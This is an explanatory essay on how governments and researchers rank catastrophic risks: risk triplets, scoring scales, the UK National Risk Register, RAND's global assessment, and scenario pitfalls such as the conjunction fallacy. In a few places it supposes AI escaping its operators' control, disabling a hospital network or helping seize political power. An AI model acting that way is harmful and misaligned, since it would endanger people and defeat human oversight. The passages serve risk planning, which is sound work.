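# Qualitative and Quantitative Methods for Ranking Catastrophic Risks

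## What is being compared when catastrophic risks are ranked?

Ranking catastrophic risks means putting possible events or processes that would cause very great harm in order of priority. Governments do this when they plan for emergencies, researchers when they choose what to study, and AI developers when they decide which dangers of their systems to guard against first. These risks can have very little in common. A new pathogen might kill hundreds of thousands of people over two years. A blackout might cut off a whole country for a week and bring down its water, fuel and telephone networks. A small group might use AI systems to seize political power, perhaps with few deaths, and then be impossible to remove. Decision-makers have to compare such different risks because money and attention given to one cannot go to the others.

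Catastrophic risks differ in the evidence available as well as in their harms. Pandemics have a long historical record. Great Britain has never had a nationwide loss of power, according to the UK Cabinet Office's *Failure of the National Electricity Transmission System (NETS)*, although other countries have had similar failures. An AI-assisted takeover has no precedent. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of its assessment of the most serious risks to the country, places pandemics and a national power outage on the same grid. Officials class AI's evolving impact as a long-term "chronic" risk and assess it by a separate method, according to the accompanying *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

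### Risk as a set of triplets

A common starting point is the definition that Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed. To analyse a risk, they argued, is to answer three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer is a triplet, and the risk is the whole set of them:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

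Here sᵢ is a scenario (a described course of events leading to harm), pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ is the damage. In an example from Kaplan's *The Words of Risk Analysis* (1997), the scenario is a fire or explosion, its likelihood is 0.01%, and its consequences are $100,000 of damage, two injuries, environmental problems and some embarrassment. So xᵢ can have several components, and the definition does not require adding them up.

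Each scenario in the list is a category of events. In Kaplan and Garrick's example from nuclear safety, "pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes. The analyst should define the categories so that no event falls into two of them. Kaplan and Garrick also add a category, "other", for everything nobody has thought of.

Probability needs a careful definition when an event has never happened. Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of confidence, which they calibrate with a lottery. Giving an event a probability of 0.02 means being as confident that it will happen as that a coupon drawn from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000 will be numbered 20 or lower. This definition allows a one-off event to have a probability, but the lottery only explains what the number means and doesn't provide a way to estimate it.

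Ranking risks therefore takes both a written scenario and numerical estimates. The scenario specifies the event whose probability and damage are being estimated. If one forecaster puts the probability of an AI-aided takeover at 1% and another at 10%, they may disagree about how likely the same event is, or one may be imagining a rigged election and the other a permanent global dictatorship. Only a written scenario can settle which. But a planner who has a vivid scenario and no probability has no reason to rank it above or below a pandemic. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies the three-part definition to AI, taking likelihood to mean the probability of events that AI causes or makes worse.

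### Words, scores and numbers

Ranking methods differ in how they fill in the triplets. A qualitative method compares risks by description, argument or verbal judgment, without numerical estimates. Its results can simply describe a risk as "small" or bigger than another, as the risk analyst Paté-Cornell points out. A semi-quantitative method gives each risk a score or a band on a scale, such as 1 to 5, whose steps need not be equal. A quantitative method estimates probabilities and harms as numbers with units, for instance a 2% chance within ten years of at least 10,000 deaths. Most real exercises mix these methods, and a score of 4 is often based on a range of numbers that is itself supported by a page of narrative.

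The type of scale determines which calculations an analyst can do with the results. An ordinal scale shows that "severe" is worse than "moderate", but not by how much. An analyst can sort risks on such a scale, find the median and count how many lie at or above a level, but cannot meaningfully add, average or multiply the ratings. An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, so differences and averages are meaningful but ratios are not. For example, 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Deaths, euros and probabilities are on ratio scales, which have a true zero. Two thousand deaths are therefore twice as many as one thousand, and multiplying a number of deaths by a probability gives a meaningful result.

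The numbers on an ordinal scale show only the order of the levels, so a ranking based on average scores can depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. In an invented example, two reviewers score the impact of risk A at 1 and 5, and that of risk B at 3 and 4. B has the higher average, 3.5 against 3. If the top level were numbered 10 instead of 5, the order of the levels would be the same, but A would average 5.5 and rank above B. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, avoids this problem by leaving ordinal consequences out of any average. The analyst can instead estimate the probability that harm reaches a stated level or a worse one, which requires only the order of the levels.

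### Expected loss and the exceedance curve

With probabilities and harms on ratio scales, an analyst can reduce a whole set of triplets to one figure. The expected loss is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability:

E = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p_N x_N

The unit of expected loss includes time. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* notes that when engineers state probabilities per year and damage in money, the expected loss is in euros per year.

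Kaplan and Garrick thought the slogan "risk is probability times consequence" was misleading, because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They preferred to show the whole range of outcomes and their probabilities with an exceedance curve, which they called a risk curve. To draw one, the analyst orders the scenarios by damage and adds up their probabilities, starting with the worst. The height of the curve at any level of harm is the probability of that much harm or more. The table shows these probabilities for two invented risks over ten years. Within each risk, at most one of the scenarios can occur.

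| Deaths | Risk A: probability of this scenario | Risk A: probability of this many or more | Risk B: probability of this scenario | Risk B: probability of this many or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 11% | 5% | 5.51% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.51% |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The two risks tie on expected loss, at 200 deaths each over the decade, but their curves cross. A is about twice as likely as B to kill at least 10,000 people, but only B can kill a million. A government that worries most about ordinary disasters would rank A first, and one that worries about disasters from which it might not recover would rank B first. Both rankings are consistent with the estimates. The tie also depends on a probability that nobody could estimate closely, because half of B's expected loss comes from a scenario with a one in ten thousand chance of happening. If the true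 chance is two in ten thousand, B's expected loss rises to 300 deaths.

In Kaplan and Garrick's scheme, an analyst who has that kind of doubt about the curve draws a family of curves. For the 90% curve, for example, the analyst is 90% confident that the true frequency at each level of damage is no higher than the curve shows. They accept that an analyst can reduce all this to a single number by assigning a value to each level of harm and taking an average, but only with "a great loss of information".

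### Unit, period, population and safeguards

Choices made before anyone estimates anything determine much of a ranking, and the first is what counts as one risk. In an earlier edition of the British register, officials scored cyber attacks on infrastructure at 3 out of 5, or "moderate", according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*. They scored a failure of the national electricity grid as "catastrophic", and The Record, a news site, pointed out that a cyber attack could cause one. The danger from cyber attacks therefore looks moderate or catastrophic depending on which entry one reads. Splitting one risk into several entries can also change the ranking. In a hypothetical case, pandemics as a class have a 6% chance and a rival risk of equal impact has a 4% chance. Dividing the pandemics into three kinds of pathogen at 2% each would move the rival to the top without changing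 any of the underlying risks.

An analyst who ranks single scenarios must also choose which version of each to use. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, distinguish a reference scenario, which represents a set of likely accidents, from the worst physically possible scenario and from the worst scenario a reasonable person would believe. British officials ask for a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for every risk. According to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), they do this to avoid comparing the best case of one risk with the worst case of another.

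Rankings also depend on the period over which likelihood is assessed. The British register covers five years for accidents and natural hazards but two years for malicious acts, on the grounds that malicious threats change faster. A hypothetical event with a constant 2% chance each year has about a 4% chance of occurring over two years and nearly 10% over five, enough to move it up one band on the register's likelihood scale. Over a century, the chance is about 87%. A short period favours risks that are already present, while a long one also includes slow processes and technologies that do not yet exist.

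A ranking depends just as much on whose deaths are counted. An epidemic that killed two million people abroad and 500 at home would rank low in a national count of deaths and very high in a global one. The largest disagreement about whom to count concerns people not yet born. Human extinction would mean about eight billion deaths among people now alive, but if future generations also count, the loss is far greater, and even a tiny probability of extinction can put it at the top of the list.

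Finally, an analyst has to say whether the ranking assumes that existing or planned protections are in place. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish a hazard, a source of danger, from the risk that remains after safeguards. The ocean is the same hazard to everyone, but crossing it is much riskier in a rowboat than in the *Queen Elizabeth*. The assumption about protections can change the results a good deal. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, but with pragmatic mitigations in place they gave only five of them a chance that high. If a list mixes the two assumptions, the risks judged without protections will rank too high relative to the others.

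### How large is "catastrophic"?

"Catastrophic" has no agreed threshold. California's SB 53, an AI safety statute, became law in September 2025. According to a bill analysis for the California Assembly, it covers risks that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. An earlier draft of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people. ITPro reported that the earlier British register used "catastrophic" for more than 1,000 deaths and tens of billions of pounds of damage. Saeri and colleagues gave their experts the examples of more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss.

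The highest of these thresholds is 20,000 times the lowest when measured in deaths, but only 100 times when measured in dollars. An AI-related accident that killed 600 people could count as a catastrophe under California's definition, but its death toll would be too low for the British scheme and far too low for the expert survey. A report that experts see a 10% chance of "catastrophe" from AI therefore conveys very little unless it gives the threshold.

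A threshold set in deaths or dollars could miss a bloodless takeover. Such a takeover might never meet the Californian definition, which also requires a single incident. Saeri and colleagues included "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" at their top level, alongside the million deaths, but they concede that the two may not be equivalent and that lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths.

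### Ranking risks and ranking actions

Even a perfect ranking of risks by size would not settle where to spend money, because that also depends on how much a given sum would reduce each risk. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a country expects an average of 1,000 deaths a year from pandemics and 200 from blackouts. Spending a further £100 million on pandemics would cut those deaths by 2%, saving 20 lives a year, while spending it on backup power would cut blackout deaths by 30%, saving 60. Backup power is therefore the better purchase, even though pandemics are the larger risk. Once the cheap improvements to the grid are finished, the next £100 million might save more lives if spent on pandemics.

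Kaplan and Garrick gave the example of a choice between two designs. If the safer one costs more, the buyer should ask what else the extra money could do, since it might reduce risk far more if spent on car safety or drinking water. In their view, nobody can call a risk acceptable in isolation, only as part of an option with its own costs and benefits. Some actions also address several risks at once. The British government keeps national stockpiles and expert response teams because many emergencies have the same consequences whatever their cause, and a planner who considers one risk at a time will undervalue these stockpiles and teams. A planner therefore needs to know more than the size of each risk, though size still matters because a very small risk leaves little harm to prevent.

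### Deep uncertainty

Kaplan and Garrick held that two rational observers with identical evidence must arrive at the same probabilities. Under deep uncertainty, people cannot agree on the probabilities, the causal model, or even the list of possible outcomes. People who argue about an AI takeover often do not share a model of how it would begin, whereas engineers who argue about a blackout share a model of how a grid fails. To deal with an incomplete list of scenarios, Kaplan and Garrick assigned a probability to the "other" category. They used Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and counted the years in which no such scenario had occurred. This method is reasonable for reactors of a familiar design with a long operating record, but it is much weaker for AI, because the systems change from year to year and the safety record of old systems is weak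 evidence about new ones. An analyst facing deep uncertainty can still write down triplets, but it is more honest to write a separate set for each disputed model and check whether the order of the risks stays the same.

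## How do national governments rank unlike risks?

Governments have to plan for emergencies even when nobody agrees on the probabilities. The British government scores very different dangers on the same scales and publishes most of the scores. Its National Risk Register, first published in 2008, is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. Departments and local emergency planners use the classified version to write response plans, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*. Since 2023 the two documents have shared a structure and a method, and officials have held back only a small amount of sensitive information, according to the Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register*. The edition of 14 July 2026 has 95 entries, made up of 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios.

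### The British procedure

Officials first ask experts in government, universities and industry what could go wrong. They want a representative set of risks rather than a complete list. The set covers the main kinds of harm, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services, so that a plan made for one emergency will also help in others. A danger may therefore be missing from the register even if officials did not judge it to be small.

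Each risk then goes to a department or agency that "owns" it and estimates its likelihood and impact. The owner usually knows the subject best, but it may have an interest in the result, because a high score could bring it money or embarrass it.

The owner's estimates are for a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst version of the risk that officials still find plausible. In the 2026 pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill with symptoms. The river-flooding scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. Officials write separate scenarios when versions of a risk would do very different damage or need different plans, so coastal, river and surface-water flooding each have their own entry. Before 2023 the pandemic scenario assumed an illness like influenza, which the Covid-19 Inquiry later criticised as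 too narrow.

Departments next estimate the chance that the scenario will occur at least once in the assessment period. For accidents and natural hazards, they use data, models and expert analysis. For attacks, they weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, as the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) explains. They then express the result as a percentage using a "yardstick", a standard vocabulary that links phrases such as "highly unlikely" to ranges of probability. The phrase "remote chance" covers everything from 0 to 5%, but the register splits that range into three bands, so analysts have to make finer distinctions than the yardstick does when they place an unlikely attack in one of them.

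Departments also score impact from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, the environment, security, public behaviour and international relations. The scores depend on the scope, scale and duration of the harm. The table combines the likelihood bands with two of the impact indicators in the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025).

| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
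|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

Each step up the scale represents roughly five times as many deaths but ten times the financial cost. The top level for deaths has no upper limit, so an accident that kills 1,100 people gets the same fatality score as a pandemic that kills hundreds of thousands. The scale was designed for national emergencies of many sizes, and it distinguishes between smaller emergencies much better than between catastrophes.

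Outside experts from industry, charities and universities then challenge the scores, to correct the information, point out uncertainty and resolve inconsistencies. For the assessment completed in 2022, officials organised some expert groups by type of risk, such as cyber attacks, and others by type of impact, such as effects on essential services. The groups organised by impact are especially useful for ranking, because their members see scores from many departments and can notice when one department has given a 4 to an impact that another would score as a 3.

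Finally, officials plot each risk on a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. On each risk's own page, lines extending from its dot show the uncertainty, which can be very large. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that, for a new entry on digital outages, the government put the likelihood anywhere from 1% to more than 25% and the impact anywhere from moderate to catastrophic. Those ranges cover three of the five likelihood bands and three of the five impact levels, so the outage could belong in any of nine cells on the 25-cell grid.

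Some dots stand for several risks, because officials group the most sensitive risks and plot the average of their scores. The average can hide a severe scenario among milder ones. In the 2025 edition, the likelihood score for conventional attacks on infrastructure fell from 4 to 3. Because that score is an average, readers cannot tell which kinds of attack became less likely.

### How seven scores become one

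The UK Government's 2025 register says that officials combine seven impact scores, which cover unlike kinds of harm, into a single overall score, but it does not give the rule for combining them. The 2026 guide adds that the most severe consequences across the seven dimensions drive the impact score. This suggests that the highest scores carry the most weight, but several formulas would fit that description.

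The choice of formula for combining scores can reverse a ranking. Suppose risk A scores 5 on essential services and 1 on the other six dimensions, while risk B scores 3 on all seven. If officials take the highest score, A gets 5 and B gets 3. If they take the average, A gets about 1.6 and B still gets 3. Neither rule is obviously right. Taking the highest score stops six mild effects from hiding one disastrous effect, but it treats a risk that is disastrous on one dimension the same as a risk that is disastrous on all seven. Dutch and Swiss officials use explicit rules for combining different harms, which outsiders can at least check and dispute.

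Officials also decide whose losses to count, and they score mainly domestic effects, even for events overseas. For example, the register includes a nuclear miscalculation that involves neither the UK nor its allies, and officials score it mostly by its effects on Britain. This is reasonable for a government planning its own emergency services, but it makes the register a poor guide to the world's worst risks.

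### Where pandemics, water and power stand

On the 2026 grid, pandemics and water infrastructure failure are both in the cell for risks with a catastrophic impact and a 5–25% likelihood over five years. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), by BCI, an organisation for business continuity professionals, describes them as the most severe risks now facing the country. The government rates a national power outage as equally catastrophic but of low likelihood.

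These three risks have the same impact score, so their likelihoods determine their order on the grid. Other pairs are harder to rank. In the 2025 edition, severe space weather was more likely than a national power outage but one impact level lower. To rank them, a planner needs a rule for trading likelihood against impact, which the grid does not provide. The government's guide lists the "most significant" risks based on both, but it includes no formula. Multiplying the two scores would not solve the problem, because risk matrices have arithmetic faults too.

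Water failure also shows how much a score can change. The 2025 edition rated its impact "minor", the lowest level. In 2026 officials raised it to the highest level, after further analysis found much larger effects on essential services than they had expected. Revising scores in response to evidence is a strength of the process, but anyone who had used the 2025 ranking to divide a budget would have put water failure near the bottom, a year before it joined pandemics at the top.

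### Two years against five

The government describes its likelihood scores for attacks and accidents as comparable, even though it assesses attacks over two years and accidents over five. The periods matched until the assessment behind the 2023 edition, when the Cabinet Office lengthened the one for non-malicious risks because it judged that experts could assess them confidently further ahead.

If the underlying rate is constant, a two-year probability p₂ can be converted into a five-year probability p₅:

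p₅ = 1 − (1 − p₂)^(5/2)

If p₂ is 5%, the chance of no attack in two years is 95%. Five years is two and a half such periods, so the chance of no attack in five years is 0.95^2.5, or about 88%, and the chance of at least one is about 12%. An attack with a 5% chance in two years is therefore on the border between the third and fourth likelihood bands, while an accident with the same underlying rate is well inside the fourth because its chance is measured over five years.

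Some attacks would move up a band if officials assessed them over five years instead of two, and none would move down. Attacks in the third band would move up if their two-year chance is above about 2%, and those in the fourth band if it is above about 11%. The method therefore makes attacks look less likely than accidents that happen at the same rate.

A constant rate is a doubtful assumption for a terrorist group that may not exist in three years, but that objection is weak for floods or equipment failures. Officials could keep the two-year estimates for attacks and convert the five-year estimates for everything else to two years, at least when they put both on one grid. The published five-year figures would still be available to planners who need them.

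### Why AI has a separate assessment

The register covers "acute" risks, meaning events with a beginning and an end that need an emergency response. It leaves out "chronic" risks, which wear down the economy, security or way of life over many years. The government counts climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the effects of AI among these. The 2020 register included chronic risks, but officials later removed them to make the document easier for emergency planners to use.

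A likelihood score is the chance that a scenario happens at least once in a set period, which makes little sense for a process that is already under way, such as climate change. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, argues that traditional probabilistic assessment is less effective for chronic risks because they are systemic and enduring.

Instead, officials review the literature on each of 26 risks, use existing scenarios and workshops to explore how it might develop, and map which chronic and acute risks are likely to affect each other. They also suggest an exercise for organisations that want to use the results. Participants pick several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and write short scenarios that combine them. They then trace the consequences of one scenario from one year ahead to 20 years or more, and choose their three most important responses. In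 one of the government's sample scenarios, AI-designed ransomware and a shortage of cyber security staff leave many firms unable to defend themselves.

This exercise ranks actions rather than the 26 risks, so it can't show whether AI deserves more or less attention than a pandemic. But it can reveal connections that a grid would miss, and it doesn't require anyone to invent a probability for a vague long-term trend.

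The division is harder to defend for AI than for climate change, because AI is a technology and some of the dangers it creates would be sudden, such as an AI system escaping its operators' control and disabling a hospital network. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include AI loss-of-control scenarios. The Cabinet Office minister did not answer directly in his written reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026). He said the government kept all its scenarios under review and already treated AI as a chronic risk, and that a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology did include loss-of-control scenarios.

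The July 2026 register kept AI in the chronic category. Its new entries include cyber attacks on water, data and police systems, and the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* links these to the rapid spread of more sophisticated AI. None of the additions the government announced was a loss-of-control scenario, but risk owners must now provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, show up in acute events or make them worse. AI can therefore raise the likelihood or impact rating of a cyber attack without having its own entry on the likelihood-impact grid.

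For some AI dangers this may be enough. A hospital needs a backup generator whether a storm, a foreign state or a malfunctioning AI system has cut off its power, and the British method is designed around such common consequences. It works less well for an AI-assisted seizure of political power, where the usual emergency responses would help very little and the government itself might have failed. Ministers have since begun to talk about AI in terms of incidents as well as trends. In October 2026 the government announced that it was preparing for serious incidents involving autonomous AI systems, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). If officials can describe such an incident well enough to prepare for it, they can probably write a reasonable worst-case scenario, even if the estimate of its likelihood would be very uncertain.

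### Ireland and the United States

Ireland describes its long-term strategic risks mostly in prose. Since 2014 the Department of the Taoiseach, the prime minister's department, has published a National Risk Assessment that groups these risks under geopolitical, economic, social, environmental and technological headings and describes why each one matters to Ireland. Officials have also put draft lists out for public consultation. The assessment does not estimate a probability and a loss for each risk, so it can cover a housing shortage, dependence on a few multinational companies for tax revenue, and disruptive technology in one document, but it cannot support a numerical ranking. Ireland has a separate national assessment for civil emergencies, which does use a likelihood and impact matrix.

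The Irish and British governments both score emergencies and describe slower changes in words. The main difference is that Irish officials use the descriptions to start a broad discussion of what could go wrong for the country, while the British analysis is closer to a workbook for people who have to test a policy or a business plan.

The United States has assessed AI alongside other global hazards in a single report. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the federal government to assess risks that could seriously set back human civilisation. The research organisation RAND did this assessment for the Department of Homeland Security and published it in 2024 as the *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. It covers six hazards: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, rapid and severe climate change, severe pandemics, and supervolcanoes.

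RAND's researchers could use numbers where they had evidence for them. Scientists can estimate how often large impacts and eruptions occur using craters, telescope surveys and volcanic deposits, and climate models give ranges for future warming. AI has no similar record, and RAND did not give it a probability that could be compared with the frequency of eruptions. The researchers described how AI could amplify other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics, and how it could destabilise institutions or lead to human disempowerment. They also compared whether risks were rising or falling, and judged that global catastrophic risk as a whole was likely to increase over the following decade.

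This design answers a question that the British register leaves open, whether AI belongs in the same discussion as pandemics and nuclear war, but it does not establish where AI ranks. It shows that the danger from AI is growing while the danger from supervolcanoes is roughly constant, but a growing risk may still be smaller than a constant one. Because RAND treats AI as an amplifier, an engineered pandemic that AI made possible could count under AI or pandemics, and anyone adding up the six risks would have to avoid counting it twice.

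### Political choices with a scientific look

Critics of risk registers argue that the scores make political decisions look like measurements. *National Risk Registers* (Hagmann and Dunn Cavelty, 2012) calls this "security scientism". It argues that registers present danger as something experts can measure objectively, which moves security decisions away from open political debate, and that a permanent catalogue of threats encourages a permanent sense of insecurity. *The flawed promise of National Security Risk Assessment* (Blagden, 2018) accepts that weighing severity against likelihood is a valuable aid to strategy, but identifies nine limitations in the British assessment and concludes that it will remain flawed until officials address them.

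Blagden was writing about an earlier version, which the government had used for its defence and security strategies since 2010. Not all of his criticisms apply to the current register, but his general point does. Data cannot establish that a thousand deaths should get about the same score as tens of billions of pounds in damage, that deaths overseas should count for little, or that public outrage belongs on the same scale as environmental damage. These are judgments about what a country values, and readers may not notice them once officials have converted them into a dot on a grid.

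The government usually replies that the register is a planning tool, not a forecast. This is a fair answer to critics who complain that a particular scenario never happened. An emergency planner can learn a lot from a scenario of a two-week flood even if the next flood lasts five days, and the exact rank of flooding hardly matters for planning stockpiles and response teams.

The reply is weaker when officials use the scores to set priorities. In *National Security Risk Assessment*, a factsheet on the earlier version of the method, UK officials warned that a higher priority did not automatically mean more money, because some capabilities cost more than others and some were already sufficient. But they also said that the risks in the top band drove the choice of capabilities. In the 2026 guide to the current method, the government similarly says that its standard scales allow organisations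 to compare threats "accurately" and prioritise their actions. To set priorities, officials need defensible comparisons between blackouts and pandemics, though they do not need to predict when the next blackout will happen. Publishing the rule that combines the seven impact scores into one would be an easy first step, since members of Parliament could then debate the weight given to each kind of harm.

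## What does a written scenario contribute, and how can it mislead?

Every score in the British register is an estimate about a written scenario, so if officials choose a poor scenario, careful scoring and a sensible formula won't fix the result.

### What a score leaves out

A hospital manager who reads that a national power outage scores 5 for impact learns only that it would be very bad. In the UK government's more useful description, everyone without a backup generator loses power instantly, and water, sewage, fuel distribution and communications fail soon afterwards. The manager can see from this that a generator may run only as long as the fuel on site lasts, and that phoning off-duty staff may be impossible. Each failure is also a point where someone could intervene. For example, the manager could store more fuel, and the government could install generators at fuel depots.

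A written scenario also lets readers challenge its assumptions, which a score of 5 alone would not show. In an earlier edition of the register, the Cabinet Office described a pandemic that might kill up to 840,000 people, and stated that it had assumed no changes in behaviour and no government success in reducing transmission. A reader can object that frightened people would stay at home whatever the government did, so the true toll would probably be lower.

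Some analysts start from a failure and leave its cause open. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the British method in 2021, describes a study for the National Infrastructure Commission in which researchers imagined failures at single points in the electricity and digital networks and traced the effects on water, rail and roads. Because the researchers lacked data on how these networks depend on each other, they mostly assumed that an asset was connected to others nearby, so the effects they traced can look more precise than they are.

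### Writing a reasonable worst case

Under the government's 2019 instructions, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published, a department that wants to add a risk must give its reasons and cite its sources. A steering group from across government then asks whether the scenario would have consequences that no other entry covers, and whether it is much more likely than entries with similar consequences. In general, there must be evidence that the event has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. For attacks, credible evidence of intent, capability and vulnerability is enough.

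The department next writes a scenario describing "a challenging yet plausible manifestation of the risk", using data, intelligence reports and historical precedents. It may consult its chief scientific adviser, the intelligence agencies, academics and the companies that run essential infrastructure. The final summary lists the main variations on the scenario, the capabilities responders would need and how long recovery would take. It also lists other risks that share a cause with this one or would make it worse. But officials score only single events, so heavy snow during a fuel shortage gets no score of its own.

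Under the 2019 rules, officials could exclude a risk if they had too little evidence to assess it, or if its impact resembled that of a more likely risk. Such rules keep the list short, but they make officials more likely to leave out unfamiliar dangers. A new technology has no accident record, and a new disease may look like a less likely version of an old one.

The method also gives the department considerable freedom in choosing how severe the worst case is. Suppose, using invented figures, that over five years there is a 2% chance of a pandemic that kills at least 800,000 people in Britain and a 6% chance of one that kills at least 50,000. Either could serve as the scenario. Both would get the top score for deaths, which starts at just over 1,000, but the milder one would be one band higher for likelihood. A department could therefore move a pandemic up the grid by writing a less severe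 scenario. Officials could prevent this by having every department follow the same rule, such as describing the level of harm that has a 1% chance of being reached or exceeded.

### Checking that the parts fit together

A scenario with many parts may contradict itself without anyone noticing. Cross-impact balance analysis is a method for finding such contradictions. Experts first choose the factors that matter, called descriptors, and give each one a few possible states, such as low, medium and high. They then score how strongly each state of one descriptor promotes or hinders each state of another, often from −3 to +3. A scenario z picks one state for every descriptor. The support that it gives to state l of descriptor j is the sum of the scores from all the other descriptors:

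θⱼ,ₗ(z) = Σ Cᵢ→ⱼ(zᵢ, l), summed over every descriptor i other than j

Here zᵢ is the state of descriptor i in the scenario, and C is the score the experts gave its influence. The scenario is consistent if, for every descriptor, no other state has more support than the one chosen.

In an invented example, a planner writes a story with a long power cut, plentiful fuel and public unrest. Experts have scored the effect of a long power cut as −3 on plentiful fuel and +3 on scarce fuel, and the effect of unrest as −1 and +1. Plentiful fuel therefore totals −4 and scarce fuel +4, so the story is inconsistent. The planner can replace the plentiful fuel with a shortage or add something that would explain it, such as a large emergency reserve. The planner then has to check the power cut and the unrest in the same way.

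*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) applies the method to Germany's energy transition. It uses 15 descriptors with three states each, which allow more than 14 million combinations, too many to check by intuition. It also varies the scores at random, with larger changes where confidence in a score is low, and measures how often a scenario stays consistent. The scores came from a language model that simulated five experts, and the paper has not been peer-reviewed, so it is better evidence of how the method works than of Germany's future.

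Ross and Ross warn that a consistent scenario may still not make a coherent narrative, and that the method does not model breaks in which a system stops following its usual rules. Many catastrophes involve such breaks. A perfectly consistent scenario can also be very unlikely.

### The case for leaving out probabilities

Some climate scientists argue that a scenario can be useful without a probability. *Storylines* (Shepherd et al., 2018) defines a storyline as a physically self-consistent account of past events, or of plausible future events or pathways. Shepherd and colleagues assign it no probability in advance and focus on what drives the events and whether those drivers are plausible.

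A researcher might take a storm that flooded a city and simulate the same storm in a world that is two degrees warmer. Scientists know fairly well how much more water warmer air can hold, but they know much less about how often the winds that produced the storm will recur. A single forecast of flood risk combines the two, so uncertainty about the winds can hide a solid result about the rain. The storyline separates them by showing roughly how much worse the flood will be if those winds return.

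Shepherd and colleagues give three other reasons for the approach. People respond more readily to an event than to a probability distribution. Planners can start from something they must protect, such as a reservoir, and work backwards to the combinations of weather and other pressures that would cause it to fail. Researchers can explore the limits of what is plausible without claiming a precision they do not have.

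These reasons support using storylines to test a flood barrier or an evacuation plan, but not ranking one storyline above another, which also requires some idea of how often each will happen. Planners can still compare actions. For example, they might prefer a barrier that holds in nine storylines to one that holds in four, though the count depends on which storylines they chose to write.

### Why details make a story convincing

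Adding a condition can never make an event more probable. The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed how common it is. In their best-known test, students read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who had cared deeply about discrimination, and were asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Of 142 students, 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

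In another of the experiments, no participant saw both options. This avoids a problem that some critics have suggested with the bank teller question, that students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would completely suspend relations that year. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, more than three times as high. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to imagine.

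The same thing happened with a natural disaster. Students estimated a 2.2% chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Others estimated a 3.1% chance of a Californian earthquake that would cause such a flood. An official who collects one detailed scenario from each department could make the same mistake and rate the best-told scenario as the most likely.

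Invented figures show how quickly details reduce a probability:

| Detail added to the scenario | Chance of this detail, given those above | Probability of the whole scenario |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills over 100,000 people in Britain within ten years | – | 10% |
| The cause is influenza | 50% | 5% |
| The virus comes from poultry farms in Asia | 60% | 3% |
| It reaches Britain in winter | 50% | 1.5% |

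The most detailed version of a scenario is the easiest to picture and the least likely. Adding detail can therefore lower a risk's rank, just as splitting the risk into several entries can. A fair ranking compares classes of similar breadth and uses the detailed scenario as an example of its class. Otherwise the likelihood has no clear meaning because, as the Royal Academy of Engineering notes, a detailed scenario may be almost certain never to occur in exactly that form.

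Multiplying the steps of a story can also make people underrate a danger. Suppose a story about an AI-assisted seizure of power has ten steps, each with an 80% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The whole story then has a chance of about 11%. This is the chance of only one route to a takeover, and other routes would add to the total, but a sceptic might mistake it for the chance of any such takeover.

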